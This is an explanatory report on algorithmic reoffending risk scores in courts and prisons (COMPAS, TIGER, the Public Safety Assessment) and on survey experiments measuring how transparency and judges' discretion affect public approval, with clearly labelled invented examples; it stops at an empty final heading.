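# Public approval of AI that predicts reoffending: the effects of transparency and human discretion

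## What are reoffending forecasts, and how open and how binding are they?

A reoffending forecast is an estimate of how likely a person is to commit a new offence after an arrest, conviction or release. Criminologists call reoffending recidivism. Nobody has a record of every offence, so studies count rearrests, reconvictions or returns to prison. Many courts, parole boards and prison services make the forecasts with software that produces a risk score, either a number or a rating of low, medium or high.

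Officials use the scores at several stages. A judge at a bail hearing may look at one when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and a sentencing judge may find one in the report on the offender's background. Parole boards use them to judge whether a prisoner can safely leave early. Prison staff choose a prisoner's security level using a similar score, meant mainly to forecast violence inside the prison.

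The systems differ in transparency (how much outsiders can find out about them) and discretion (how freely officials can decide what weight to give a score). Both may affect public approval, which here means agreement that officials should use a system at all.

### From a record to a score

Most of the data come from official files, which record age, the current charge, earlier convictions, missed court dates and broken parole conditions. Some tools add facts about work, schooling or drug use, which staff collect in an interview. Prison tools use similar data. The Utah Department of Corrections' *Inmate Classification* (2024) scores men on the severity of the current offence, past violence in institutions, violent convictions, earlier prison terms and age.

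To decide how much each fact should count, developers go back to people whom the courts or prisons dealt with years ago and check who was in trouble again within, say, two years. A common method is logistic regression, which adds up the facts, each with its own weight, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of rearrest, each $x$ is a fact about the person, and the $b$'s are the weights that best fit the old cases. In 2021, Louisiana State University (LSU) described this method for new models that would treat men and women separately. The researchers tested the models by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine, checked the forecasts on the tenth, and repeated this until they had used every part as the check.

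Developers can also round the weights to whole points, so a clerk can work out the score by hand. The following table is an invented example for bail hearings.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at arrest | Under 25: 2. From 25 to 39: 1. 40 or over: 0 |
| Earlier convictions | None: 0. One or two: 2. Three or more: 4 |
| Missed a court date in the past two years | No: 0. Yes: 2 |
| In work or education | Yes: 0. No: 1 |

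Mara Reed, an invented defendant, is 23. She has one earlier conviction, has never missed a court date and has no job. Her points total 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5. To see what 5 points means, the court needs the developers' old cases, also invented here. They cover 1,000 people, sorted by the points band each would have fallen into.

| Band | Points | People | Rearrested within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
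| Low | 0 to 3 | 500 | 75 (15%) |
| Medium | 4 to 6 | 300 | 105 (35%) |
| High | 7 to 9 | 200 | 120 (60%) |

Reed is rated medium risk. Her 35% comes from 300 other people, of whom 105 reoffended and 195 did not, and the table cannot show which group she will fall into. Experts similarly told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that officials may learn from a tool that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without learning which 40.

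Someone also has to choose the cut-offs between bands. The Oklahoma Department of Corrections, for instance, adds up each male prisoner's points on seven items and assigns minimum security for 7 points or fewer, medium for 8 to 18 and maximum for 19 or more. Statistics can inform these cut-offs, but how much risk to accept is a policy decision.

### Three degrees of discretion

Suppose the invented court pairs each band with a recommendation. Low means release without conditions, medium means release with weekly reporting to an officer, and high means detention until trial. At the hearing, the judge learns that Reed starts a job on Monday and that an aunt has offered to drive her to court. The judge wants to release Reed without conditions.

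If the judge may ignore the score, her order need not mention the 5 points. If she must weigh the score and give reasons for departing from it, she can still release Reed without conditions, but she has to write down the job and the aunt as her reasons, and a higher court can later review them. Such a departure is called an override. If the score is binding, she must order weekly reporting because Reed has 5 points, and she cannot take the aunt into account.

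The same rules would also restrain a harsher judge. A judge who disliked Reed and wanted to lock her up could do so freely if the score were only advice, would need a defensible reason if the court required one, and could not do so if the score were binding. So one survey respondent may take "discretion" to mean mercy, and another may take it to mean arbitrary severity. Supporters of binding scores usually argue that they treat like cases alike and save time, while critics usually object that no scoring table can include every relevant factor.

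Prisons offer examples of the duty to give reasons. The Utah Department of Corrections says it uses a scoring system for consistency and fairness, but it lets staff place a prisoner at a level other than the scored one if they justify doing so in writing. The Alabama Department of Corrections (2026) allows "discretionary overrides" when professional judgement supports a different custody level from the scored one.

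### Four kinds of transparency

Transparency is a looser word than discretion. People use it for at least four things, and Reed would learn something different from each.

Public oversight means that a body outside the agency, such as a legislature, an auditor or a citizens' panel, can examine the system and perhaps stop it. An auditor of the invented court could find out who built the table, how old the 1,000 cases are and whether the county ever checked them against its own population. Reed herself might learn nothing about her 5 points. She would have to rely on the auditor's assurance, and how far she could trust it would depend on the auditor's access and independence.

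With readable logic, the court publishes the factors, points and bands so that anyone can recompute a score. If a clerk had entered a dismissed charge against Reed as a conviction, her lawyer could use the table to show that the error added 2 points and that her correct total of 3 puts her in the low band. Publication helps less when a model has hundreds of interacting variables, because outsiders may be unable to follow it even with the full code.

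Explaining one decision reveals less than publishing the table. The court would tell Reed that her age and her conviction added 2 points each and her lack of work added 1, and that without the conviction she would have been rated low risk. It could do this while keeping the table secret. She would understand her own result, but she could not tell how the court scores a 45-year-old with three convictions, or whether the points are sensible.

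Published error rates show how often the system has been wrong over many cases. In the invented data, the police did not rearrest 700 people. If the court treats both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, 275 of the 700 (195 medium and 80 high) are false positives, people rated likely to reoffend who do not, which is a rate of 39%. If only a high score counts, the rate falls to 11% (80 of 700), but the tool misses 180 of the 300 people who did reoffend, up from 75. These figures would not explain how Reed got her 5 points, but her lawyer could use them to argue that the court should not read much into a medium score. If the court broke them down by race or sex, the public could see whether errors are more common for one group.

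An agency can supply any one of the four while withholding the rest, so if a survey describes a system only as "transparent", respondents have to guess which kind of transparency is meant.

### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

The best-known tool with a secret method is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the American company Northpointe (now Equivant) developed. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 based on a person's criminal record and an interview. The company treats the weights as a trade secret.

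The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered that secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included COMPAS charts that showed a high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because he was not allowed to see how it was calculated.

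The court rejected the argument, reasoning that Loomis had seen the score itself and could check his interview answers and criminal record for mistakes. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may consider the score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry a written warning stating, among other things, that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors and that the scores are based on group data. The score is therefore advisory, and judges may give it only limited weight. A Wisconsin judge must give reasons that would support the sentence without the score, whereas the judge in the invented court had to give reasons for departing from the score.

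COMPAS also shows that a tool can be transparent in one way but not another, since error rates were published while the formula stayed secret. In its 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, ProPublica matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests and reported a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures) developed the Public Safety Assessment for decisions about release before trial. The assessment uses nine factors, all from the defendant's age and record, and requires no interview. The factors and their points are public, so a defence lawyer can recalculate a score in a minute or two. On the scale for new arrests, for example, a pending charge adds 3 points, being 22 or younger adds 2, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction adds 1. Local courts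 pair the scores with recommended conditions of release, and the judge decides whether to follow them.

COMPAS, as Wisconsin uses it, and the Public Safety Assessment are both advisory. They differ mainly in whether outsiders can see how the scores are calculated. Louisiana has come much closer to making a score binding.

### Louisiana's TIGER

TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) grew out of a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Louisiana's corrections department built it with LSU researchers on a $1.75 million grant. ProPublica and Verite News investigated the tool in April 2025. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that its purpose was to find the people at highest risk and give them many services, such as therapy and job training. From 2018, the scores were also one of several considerations in parole decisions.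 LSU reported that one man left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of his low-risk TIGER score.

The Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 11 (SB 5)* (2024) changed the state's parole rule by setting five conditions. A prisoner needs a low-risk rating, three years without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release programming if the prison offers it, substance abuse treatment where applicable, and a course or certificate in literacy, basic education or job skills. Patrick McMath, the senator who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to stop hopeless petitions from crowding out deserving ones, though ProPublica found that the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023.

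A moderate or high rating rules out parole, whatever the board thinks. If the rating is low, the board still has to vote, and the new law requires that vote to be unanimous. The rule mostly affects people with older offences, because the Louisiana Legislature's *ACT 6 (HB 9)* (2024) ended parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024. Seven national experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

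Two prisoners' cases illustrate what changed when the board lost its discretion. Alonzo Allen, serving 40 years on drug and gun charges, came before the board in 2021 with a moderate score. His warden praised his work on his addictions, and a board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver. Calvin Alexander, who was 70 and nearly blind, had the same score and a similar criminal history. He was preparing for a hearing in September 2024 when officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. Allen's success cannot show that the board generally judged better than the score, but the men's records were so alike that the rule probably explains why they were treated differently.

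TIGER is only partly open. The legislature voted on the low-risk condition in public, but its act does not name the tool. The act requires only a validated instrument that the head of the corrections department approves, so the department could apparently switch to another one without a new vote. Reporters could list many of the factors, including work history, age at first arrest and past parole revocations, but Alexander said that prisoners had no idea how officials arrive at the scores. A full explanation might not have helped him much, because most of the factors lie in the past and none reflects what a prisoner has done in prison to change. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, sees a constitutional problem, because a score that good behavior cannot lower seems to lengthen punishment after the fact.

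Paroles have since fallen sharply, though the score is only one of the causes. In a follow-up, ProPublica counted 185 paroles in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. At the earlier success rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles, so the board also became stricter with the people who still reached it. Landry had by then appointed five of its seven members. The board's director, Francis Abbott, also pointed to a 2017 reform, under which many of the easier cases had been released years earlier. The score itself led the board to cancel at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024.

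### Michigan's pilot

Michigan's new prisoner classification system is only marginally relevant here because it concerns security levels, not parole. Mathews (2026) reported in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* that the state's corrections department planned to start a pilot at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. Recidiviz, a nonprofit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states, helped develop the tool. As of 4 December, there seem to be no news reports that the pilot has begun.

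The system forecasts violence in custody. The forecast informs the choice among four levels (I, II, IV and V; there is no III), which determine how freely a prisoner can move and which activities he can join. FOX 2's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence* describes Level I as allowing the most movement and focusing on preparation for release, and Level V as close supervision with programmes against violence. The department's director spoke of matching people's "current behaviors and needs", and the system, unlike TIGER, is meant to take in new data continuously, so a prisoner could in principle improve his rating.

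Little information is available about the tool's openness or about staff discretion. The department expects its predictions to become about 30% more accurate, but *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) notes that its announcement does not explain the calculation. The announcement also does not state which data the tool uses, how the state will check for bias, or whether staff can override a classification. Although FOX 2 called the tool artificial intelligence, the department's announcement did not.

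Michigan's existing rules lean towards human judgement. The version of the Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification* current in September 2024 defines a prisoner's classification as a determination "based on the experience of correctional administrators", and an older Michigan Department of Corrections policy gives responsibility for placement to a committee appointed by the warden. The state has not said that the pilot will keep this arrangement, though it would be natural to do so.

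### How researchers measure approval

Abbott defended Louisiana's 2024 changes by saying they "reflect the will of the citizens of Louisiana". An election cannot show that citizens wanted the score rule in particular, because it came in a package that also required unanimous votes, lengthened the wait between applications and nearly abolished parole. Researchers use survey experiments to try to measure support for each part of such a package separately.

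In a vignette experiment, randomly assigned groups read versions of a short scenario that differ in a few chosen details. Four groups might read about the invented bail court, with versions varying in whether the court publishes the points table and whether the judge may depart from the score. Everyone would then answer whether courts should use the system. Suppose the shares who approve are as follows (these figures are also invented).

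| | Judge may depart | Score is binding |
|---|---|---|
| Table published | 60% | 50% |
| Table secret | 50% | 30% |

Participants were randomly assigned what to read, so with large enough groups the differences in approval reflect almost entirely the wording. Publishing the table raises approval by 15 points on average, from 40% to 55%, and so does giving judges discretion. But discretion adds 20 points when the table is secret and only 10 when it is public. This difference, called an interaction, would suggest that people want a judge's protection most when they cannot inspect the tool. An experiment that varied only discretion would miss it.

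A conjoint experiment varies many more features at once. Respondents see profiles of two systems and choose the one they prefer, usually several times. The profiles vary at random in accuracy, developer, openness, the judge's freedom and perhaps cost. Researchers estimate how much each feature changes the chance that a profile is chosen, averaged over all combinations of the others, so they can compare the effect of discretion with that of, say, ten points of accuracy. A forced choice shows only which system respondents prefer. Someone who would ban both still has to pick one, so careful researchers ask about approval separately.

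Both methods measure reactions to a few lines of text, usually from people with no stake in the case. A study may also find no effect even if there is one, because its groups were too small to detect a modest difference or because readers skimmed past the key sentence. To check for skimming, some researchers ask participants afterwards what the scenario said about the judge.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the design. Approval, trust, perceived fairness and reliance are often grouped together, but a person can easily be high on one and low on another. Someone may distrust Reed's score and still approve of the court's system because the judge can overrule the score. Someone else may trust the score but think the procedure unfair because Reed never got to speak. Psychologists call this concern procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how officials reach a decision, whatever they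 decide. Alexander's complaint was partly about procedural justice, since he lost the chance of a hearing as well as the chance of release.

Reliance is how far people follow a score once they have it. Researchers can measure it by asking for an estimate before and after people see the score. If a judge first puts Reed's risk at 20%, then sees the 35% for Reed's band and moves to 26%, the judge has moved 6 of the 15 points towards the score, a weight of 0.4. A weight near zero may be a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, but researchers would need a comparison group with a human adviser to be sure. The measure makes sense only where officials have discretion, because a binding score leads to the same order whatever the judge thinks of Reed's risk.

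## Do people accept reoffending forecasts at all?

The Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018) reported that 56% of US adults considered automated risk scores for people up for parole unacceptable, while 42% considered them acceptable. People in Pew's survey were often sceptical of algorithms for reasons that included privacy, according to *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) from the University of Pittsburgh's Pitt Cyber institute. The poll came four years before ChatGPT, so opinion may have shifted since, in either direction. Newer academic surveys mostly measure trust or perceived fairness, which cannot show whether most Americans still find these scores unacceptable.

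### How much risk is acceptable

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Palo Alto University's *Bail reform* summarises a survey in which two psychologists, Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss (2020), asked a representative sample of 420 Californians about the law, using wording close to that on a ballot paper. Few respondents knew about the law, and those who did disagreed about it. Only 16% thought the new system would reduce racial and economic disparities. Nearly everyone else split evenly between expecting no change and expecting things to get worse. Opponents later forced a referendum, and voters rejected the law in November 2020, though many may have been voting about cash bail and not algorithms.

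Scurich and Krauss also asked how likely a defendant would have to be to miss court or commit a new crime before a judge should refuse release. The median respondent would release anyone with a risk of 33% or less and detain anyone with a risk of 60% or more. Between those thresholds, someone has to decide the case on other grounds. In the invented bail court, the median respondent would release the low band (15%) and detain the high band (60%). Mara Reed, at 35%, is just above the threshold for release and well below the threshold for detention. This comparison is loose because the invented rates count only rearrests, over two years, whereas the Californians were also thinking of missed court dates.

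The answers also varied widely, so a court that adopted the medians would still set a cutoff that many people disagree with. Respondents accepted most of the usual risk factors but thought a defendant's age mattered less than the others. That view could conflict with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores young defendants as riskier.

Still, these Californians were willing to name a fairly high risk that they would tolerate. A judge could apply the same thresholds to her own guess without software. So some of the resistance to risk scores may be to the software rather than to forecasting.

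### The same assessment from a person or a model

University of Toronto researchers Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) tested this with loans in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*. They showed online participants profiles of loan applicants, each with an assessment of whether the applicant would repay. Some participants read that a statistical model had made the assessments and others read that a human analyst had, but the assessments were identical. The researchers also varied whether the errors fell on men and women alike or were biased against women.

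Participants thought the model was less accurate, less fair and harder to understand than the loan analyst, although both performed equally well. This gap appeared after participants saw a single wrong assessment, and it widened when the errors disadvantaged women. They judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model, so they apparently cared who had made the assessment. These findings may not apply to public approval of reoffending forecasts, because the study involved a loan analyst rather than a judge and measured perceived fairness rather than approval.

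Several courtroom experiments have also found some preference for human judgment over AI. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) describes one by Chen and colleagues, in which participants rated a human judge's procedure as fairer than a robot judge's in a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a sentencing decision. In another, by Hayashi and colleagues, participants acted as jurors in a case of robbery and killing. The participants followed sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI system, but relied more on the experts when they wanted a heavier sentence.

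Watamura and colleagues found no such preference in their own two experiments. In Japan, citizens can sit with professional judges and help decide both the verdict and the sentence. The researchers asked Japanese adults to imagine doing this in a murder case and to choose a sentence on a scale from 1 (a suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). A judge and an AI system had made opposite recommendations. If participants favoured the judge, they should have chosen higher numbers when the judge recommended prison than when the AI system did.

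They did not do so in either experiment, but responded to the facts of the case. A woman who had killed a violent husband received an average of 3.43, compared with 5.20 for a woman who had killed a chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him. In the second experiment, a man whose dying mother had wanted to die received 3.64, compared with 5.98 for a man whose mother had pressed him to move out.

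The researchers suggest that people may value an AI system's objectivity in criminal cases, or that ChatGPT has made AI more familiar. They also suspect that journals publish too few null results, which would make algorithm aversion look more common than it is. But no group decided without advice, so participants may have ignored the judge and the AI system equally, which would produce the same results as trusting them equally. The researchers also excluded more than half of the participants (948 of 1,735 and 871 of 1,731) for failing questions about the story, although the remaining groups were large enough to detect fairly small effects. Finally, participants were deciding how much punishment a killer deserved, not whether he would kill again.

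### Replacing a judge, advising a judge, scoring a prisoner

Much of the disagreement probably arises because people were reacting to different things. For *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans, half for a story about bail and half for one about sentencing. Each participant read about a judge who relied entirely on expertise, entirely on an AI tool, or on both. Participants then picked words that fitted the story from a list. The researchers added a point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and subtracted one for each negative word, such as "biased". Participants also rated legitimacy and procedural justice on scales from 1 to 5.

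| Average rating | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |
| Legitimacy | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |

The judge's word score fell by 1.61 points when she used the tool alongside her own expertise, and by another 4.18, nearly three-quarters of the total fall, when she relied on the tool alone. The two rating scales moved much less, perhaps because most of their items were about judges in general ("Judges are fair and impartial"), and a short story about one judge is unlikely to change people's views of all judges. The judge who relied entirely on the tool resembles a judge bound by its score, except that she chose to defer to it, and participants may have blamed her for that choice.

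Acceptance also depends on what the software decides. Participants in the same experiment chose less favourable words for AI in sentencing than in bail. In an earlier survey, *Judicial leadership matters (yet again)*, Fine and Marsh (2024) asked 150 Americans how far they would trust AI with various court tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust was low for setting fines and fees at sentencing, with an average of 2.66, and lower for decisions affecting liberty, with averages of 2.48 for deciding who is eligible for bail and 2.24 for deciding the length of a sentence.

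Acceptance may also depend on whether software gathers facts or draws conclusions from them. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) asked 269 Lithuanians how much automation would produce the fairest verdict at four stages of a judge's work. For gathering information, 40% chose an intermediate level of automation. For analysing the information, choosing a decision and carrying it out, 17% to 21% did, and low automation was the most common answer. The study counted predictions as part of the analysis, so a risk score belongs to a stage where respondents wanted less automation. This was a convenience sample, but the result suggests that a pollster could raise support by describing a risk score as "information for the judge" and lower it by saying that software analyses the defendant.

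Advice from a machine does not always make a decision seem less fair. Barysė and Sarel describe an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach on predictive policing, school admissions and refugees. People thought full automation was the least fair, but they preferred a mixture with a lot of human involvement to purely human decisions. In the American courtroom experiment, people rated the judge without AI highest. Perhaps they already trust a judge more than a police department or an admissions office, and so see less need for help.

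Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes in many fields. People tend to support AI more when they think it adds to what humans can do, and less when they think it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. A parole score can do all three, so a Louisianan could, without contradiction, have approved of TIGER when it only informed the parole board and opposed it once a score could rule out parole.

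Pew asked a different question, about scoring prisoners. Some people may object because they oppose early release altogether. Others may think it wrong to keep someone in prison because of what similar people did, whether a computer or a psychologist works out the odds. Both groups would count towards Pew's 56%, but they don't necessarily prefer humans to algorithms, and giving a judge the final say might not change their minds. The 56% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans reject AI in court, and greater transparency or discretion is unlikely to win over everyone who objected.

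### Race and trust in judges

Black Americans have particular reason to care how much discretion judges have. Fine and colleagues cite Pew data in which 84% of Black adults believed the courts and the police treat Black people less fairly than white people. Someone with that belief might welcome a tool that restrains a biased judge, or might fear that the tool learned from biased decisions. The researchers recruited about 600 Black, 600 Hispanic and 600 white participants to compare the groups.

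Black participants gave the judges an average legitimacy rating of 3.30, compared with 3.21 from white and 3.19 from Hispanic participants. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Black participants were more open to AI, but the figures do not really support that because they are averages over all three stories, including the one in which the judge used no AI. To show a difference in openness, AI would have to change one group's ratings more than another's, and the researchers found no significant difference of that kind for legitimacy. For procedural justice, the effect of AI did vary by race, but how it varied depended on whether the story was about bail or sentencing. This pattern, from one experiment, is too complicated to support a general claim about what Black Americans think of AI in court.

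The researchers found a clearer difference between Black and white participants when they asked how much participants trusted AI in the justice system and how much they thought judges trusted it. Each extra point of trust that participants attributed to judges went with about 0.38 of a point more trust of their own, and this slope was 0.27 steeper for Black participants than for white ones. Fine and Marsh had found a similar but weaker relationship, with a slope of 0.29. They probably overstated its statistical certainty, because they analysed 755 answers from about 150 people as if each had come from a different person.

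Judges might therefore be able to increase public approval of a tool by endorsing it, but neither experiment varied what participants heard about judges' trust. People who already like AI may instead assume that judges like it too. Researchers could test whether an endorsement raises approval by telling a random half of participants that local judges trust the tool.

Fine and Marsh also report that people with no more than a high school education trusted AI more than graduates did, but the high school group contained only 14 people. One participant thought it would be fairest for judges to use AI to inform their decisions, but said that "as a criminal" they would rather have a judge decide, in the hope of appealing to the judge's humanity. People may want a different procedure for themselves than for defendants in general.

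### People who have been through parole

Most survey participants have to imagine being judged, but *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (Savage, Nava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 men who had experienced it. The men had spent a median of 17 years in California prisons, and most were Hispanic. They answered ten open questions on paper, at their own pace, because the researchers worried that live interviews would distress them. One researcher had also spent more than 25 years in prison.

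The men had little faith in human discretion. Several said parole commissioners took plain speech as a sign that a man had not changed and educated speech as a sign that he was manipulating them. One said certain commissioners "expect us to sound ignorant". Others said they had learned how hearings worked only from fellow prisoners, who compared notes on each commissioner's habits and favourite questions.

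They wanted software that would help them make their case. Some imagined an app that would collect their certificates and sort them under the headings the parole board uses. Others wanted help with the board's vocabulary, or translations so that Spanish-speaking relatives could gather documents and write letters of support. Such tools would record what a man had done to change while in prison, which TIGER's factors leave out.

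The men's answers do not show that former prisoners approve of risk scores. The researchers asked which tools the men would like, not whether a board should use a forecast against them. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, which may have steered the men towards helpful assistants. All of the men had won release, and men whom the board kept turning down might have answered differently. Still, the answers cast some doubt on the idea that people subject to these decisions would always rather have a human decide. One man thought that if an AI system had assessed a prisoner's progress, a commissioner who went against it would have to "clearly articulate why".

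## What happens when an experiment varies both transparency and discretion?

Most of the courtroom experiments described so far compared a person's assessment with a machine's. To learn whether people care more about transparency or about a judge's discretion, researchers have to vary both in one study. Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022) varied both in *Public Perception on Authority, Transparency, and Bias of AI in Courts*, using a forecast that helps judges decide on early release from prison. The four economists, all at the University of Hamburg, surveyed 2,864 people in the UK in October and November 2021. Their study seems to have remained a working paper, dated January 2022.

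### The Hamburg experiment

The researchers first used pictures with short captions to explain that judges sometimes decide whether to release a prisoner early, and that an AI system trained on past cases could estimate the prisoner's chance of reoffending. They warned participants that judges can have hidden prejudices and that random factors can sway them. They added that AI can also be biased, and that removing sensitive facts such as ethnicity from its data might make it less accurate. Participants then rated how biased the average judge is and whether AI would be more or less biased.

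Each participant then read one of eight versions of a scenario. In every version, an AI system rates prisoners as low, middle or high risk, using facts about their criminal involvement, family relationships, social exclusion and attitudes. The versions differed in three details, each with two settings.

| Detail | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A federal institution develops the tool | A private company develops the tool |
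| Discretion | The judge decides whether and how far to use the risk score | The judge must take the risk score into account |
| Discrimination | Developers adjust the data or the model to prevent discrimination | Developers make no adjustment |

Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that criminal courts should implement the AI in the scenario. This question measures approval directly. The average answer was 3.24, slightly above the midpoint.

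| Comparison | Average approval | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal institution or private company | 3.35 or 3.14 | 0.21 | below 0.001 |
| Judge free or obliged to use the score | 3.27 or 3.21 | 0.06 | 0.823 |
| Adjustment for discrimination or none | 3.24 or 3.25 | −0.01 | 0.968 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the detail made no difference. Only the developer had a statistically significant effect at the usual threshold of 0.05.

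The researchers also used ordered logistic regression, a relative of the formula that turns a prisoner's record into a probability. It estimates how much each detail changes the odds that a participant gives a more favourable answer. The coefficient for a federal developer was 0.344, and coefficients of this kind become odds ratios when one raises $e$ to their power:

$$e^{0.344} \approx 1.41$$

A federal developer thus raised the odds of a more favourable answer by about 41%, though this is a smaller change in approval than it may sound. Another analysis looked only at whether each participant's view was favourable or not. Its estimates imply that when the judge was free to decide whether to use the score and the developers made no adjustment for discrimination, about 52% favoured a privately developed tool and 60% a federally developed one. Requiring the judge to use the score would lower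 support for the privately developed tool from 52% to about 50%.

### How large could the effect of discretion be?

The p-value of 0.823 for discretion is so high partly because the researchers corrected for testing eleven hypotheses. Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely, so they raised all their p-values to compensate. In the regression, the coefficient for obliging the judge to use the score was −0.106, with a standard error of 0.070, which corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.13. That is still not significant, but it is much weaker evidence that discretion makes no difference than 0.823 appears to be.

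A range of plausible effects is more informative. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.05, and 1,411 people read about a free judge while 1,453 read about an obliged one. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore

$$1.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{1411} + \frac{1}{1453}} \approx 0.039$$

The estimate of 0.06, plus or minus about two standard errors, gives a range from −0.02 to 0.14. So discretion may have lowered approval trivially or raised it by as much as about a seventh of a point. In terms of shares, the increase could have been as large as about six percentage points.

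The same calculation for transparency gives a range from 0.13 to 0.29. The two effects differ by 0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.11, so the federal developer probably mattered more than the judge's discretion. The evidence for that comparison is stronger than the evidence that people don't care about discretion.

One of the researchers' checks also suggests a small effect. When they excluded the 6.4% of participants who had failed a comprehension question, the coefficient for obliging the judge was −0.232 for a privately developed, unadjusted tool. This is weak evidence because the result is significant only at the lenient 10% level and they ran many such checks.

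Strong opposing feelings may also have averaged out to near zero, if some participants associated discretion with mercy and others with arbitrary severity. The researchers asked all participants to write down the good and bad effects they expected from the AI. These texts might have revealed such a split, but the researchers used them mainly to train a program that scored the participants' later conversations.

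### Whether one safeguard makes up for the other

In the invented bail court, giving the judge discretion raised approval by 10 percentage points more when the scoring table was secret than when it was public. If real people responded this way, an agency that could not make its tool public could partly make up for the lost approval by giving judges discretion. We can calculate the Hamburg averages for the four combinations of developer and judge from the published figures, to within two or three hundredths of a point.

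| | Judge free | Judge obliged to use the score |
|---|---|---|
| Federal institution | 3.37 | 3.33 |
| Private company | 3.18 | 3.10 |

Discretion added about 0.04 when a federal institution developed the tool and about 0.08 when a company did. The pattern resembles the invented one, but the difference between the two effects has a margin of error of about 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance. The interaction was not significant in the regression either.

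An interaction as large as the one in the invented court is unlikely. In the analysis of favourable and unfavourable views, the effect of discretion differed between the two kinds of developer by only about one percentage point, with a margin of error of about seven points. A substitution effect of a few points could have gone undetected, because interactions are harder to estimate than single effects. In these data, though, transparency and discretion seem to affect approval more or less separately, and discretion has little effect.

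### What counted as transparent

Participants may have preferred the federal tool because they trusted the government more than companies, or disliked the idea of a business profiting from decisions about prison, rather than because of transparency. Hüning and colleagues mention only who develops the tool when they summarise the scenarios. Elsewhere they describe the public version as more open to oversight, with freely accessible code, so participants may have read about those features too. Either way, the experiment cannot separate the effect of those features from the effect of who developed the tool. The word "federal" may also have confused participants, since the UK is not a federation.

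Of the four kinds of transparency, this one is closest to public oversight. *Normative preferences over AI system design in criminal courts* (Woemmel, 2021), the plan registered before data collection, describes the contrast as high or low "public oversight". Nobody in the study learned why a particular prisoner had received a score or how often the scores had been wrong.

The experiment's contrast between transparent and opaque tools does not fit real tools well. TIGER, built by a state agency and a state university, would count as transparent even though prisoners do not know how officials arrive at their scores. The Public Safety Assessment, which came from a private foundation, would be closer to the opaque version even though its points are public. The Hamburg result is therefore weak evidence that an agency would raise approval by 0.21 points if it published its scoring table. It is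 better evidence about whether to buy a tool from a company or have a public body build one.

### What counted as discretion

The judge who had to "incorporate" the score could still override a high one, which Louisiana's parole board can no longer do.

All participants read that judges generally treat the forecast as one of the main factors in early release, which narrowed the contrast further. A participant could therefore picture much the same hearing whether the judge was free or obliged to use the forecast. The researchers suggest that future experiments should include fully automated decisions.

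The warning about prejudiced judges may also have shrunk a difference between groups, though it cannot explain one, because everyone received it. People who have just read that judges can be prejudiced have less reason to value a judge's discretion. Participants who thought judges were more biased favoured the AI more. Those who thought AI was the more biased of the two favoured it much less, and each step towards that view on a five-point scale was associated with about 43% lower odds of a favourable answer. These are correlations, and people who already dislike AI may assume that it is biased. Still, approval varied more with participants' beliefs about bias than with anything the researchers changed in the scenario.

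### Different versions on different days

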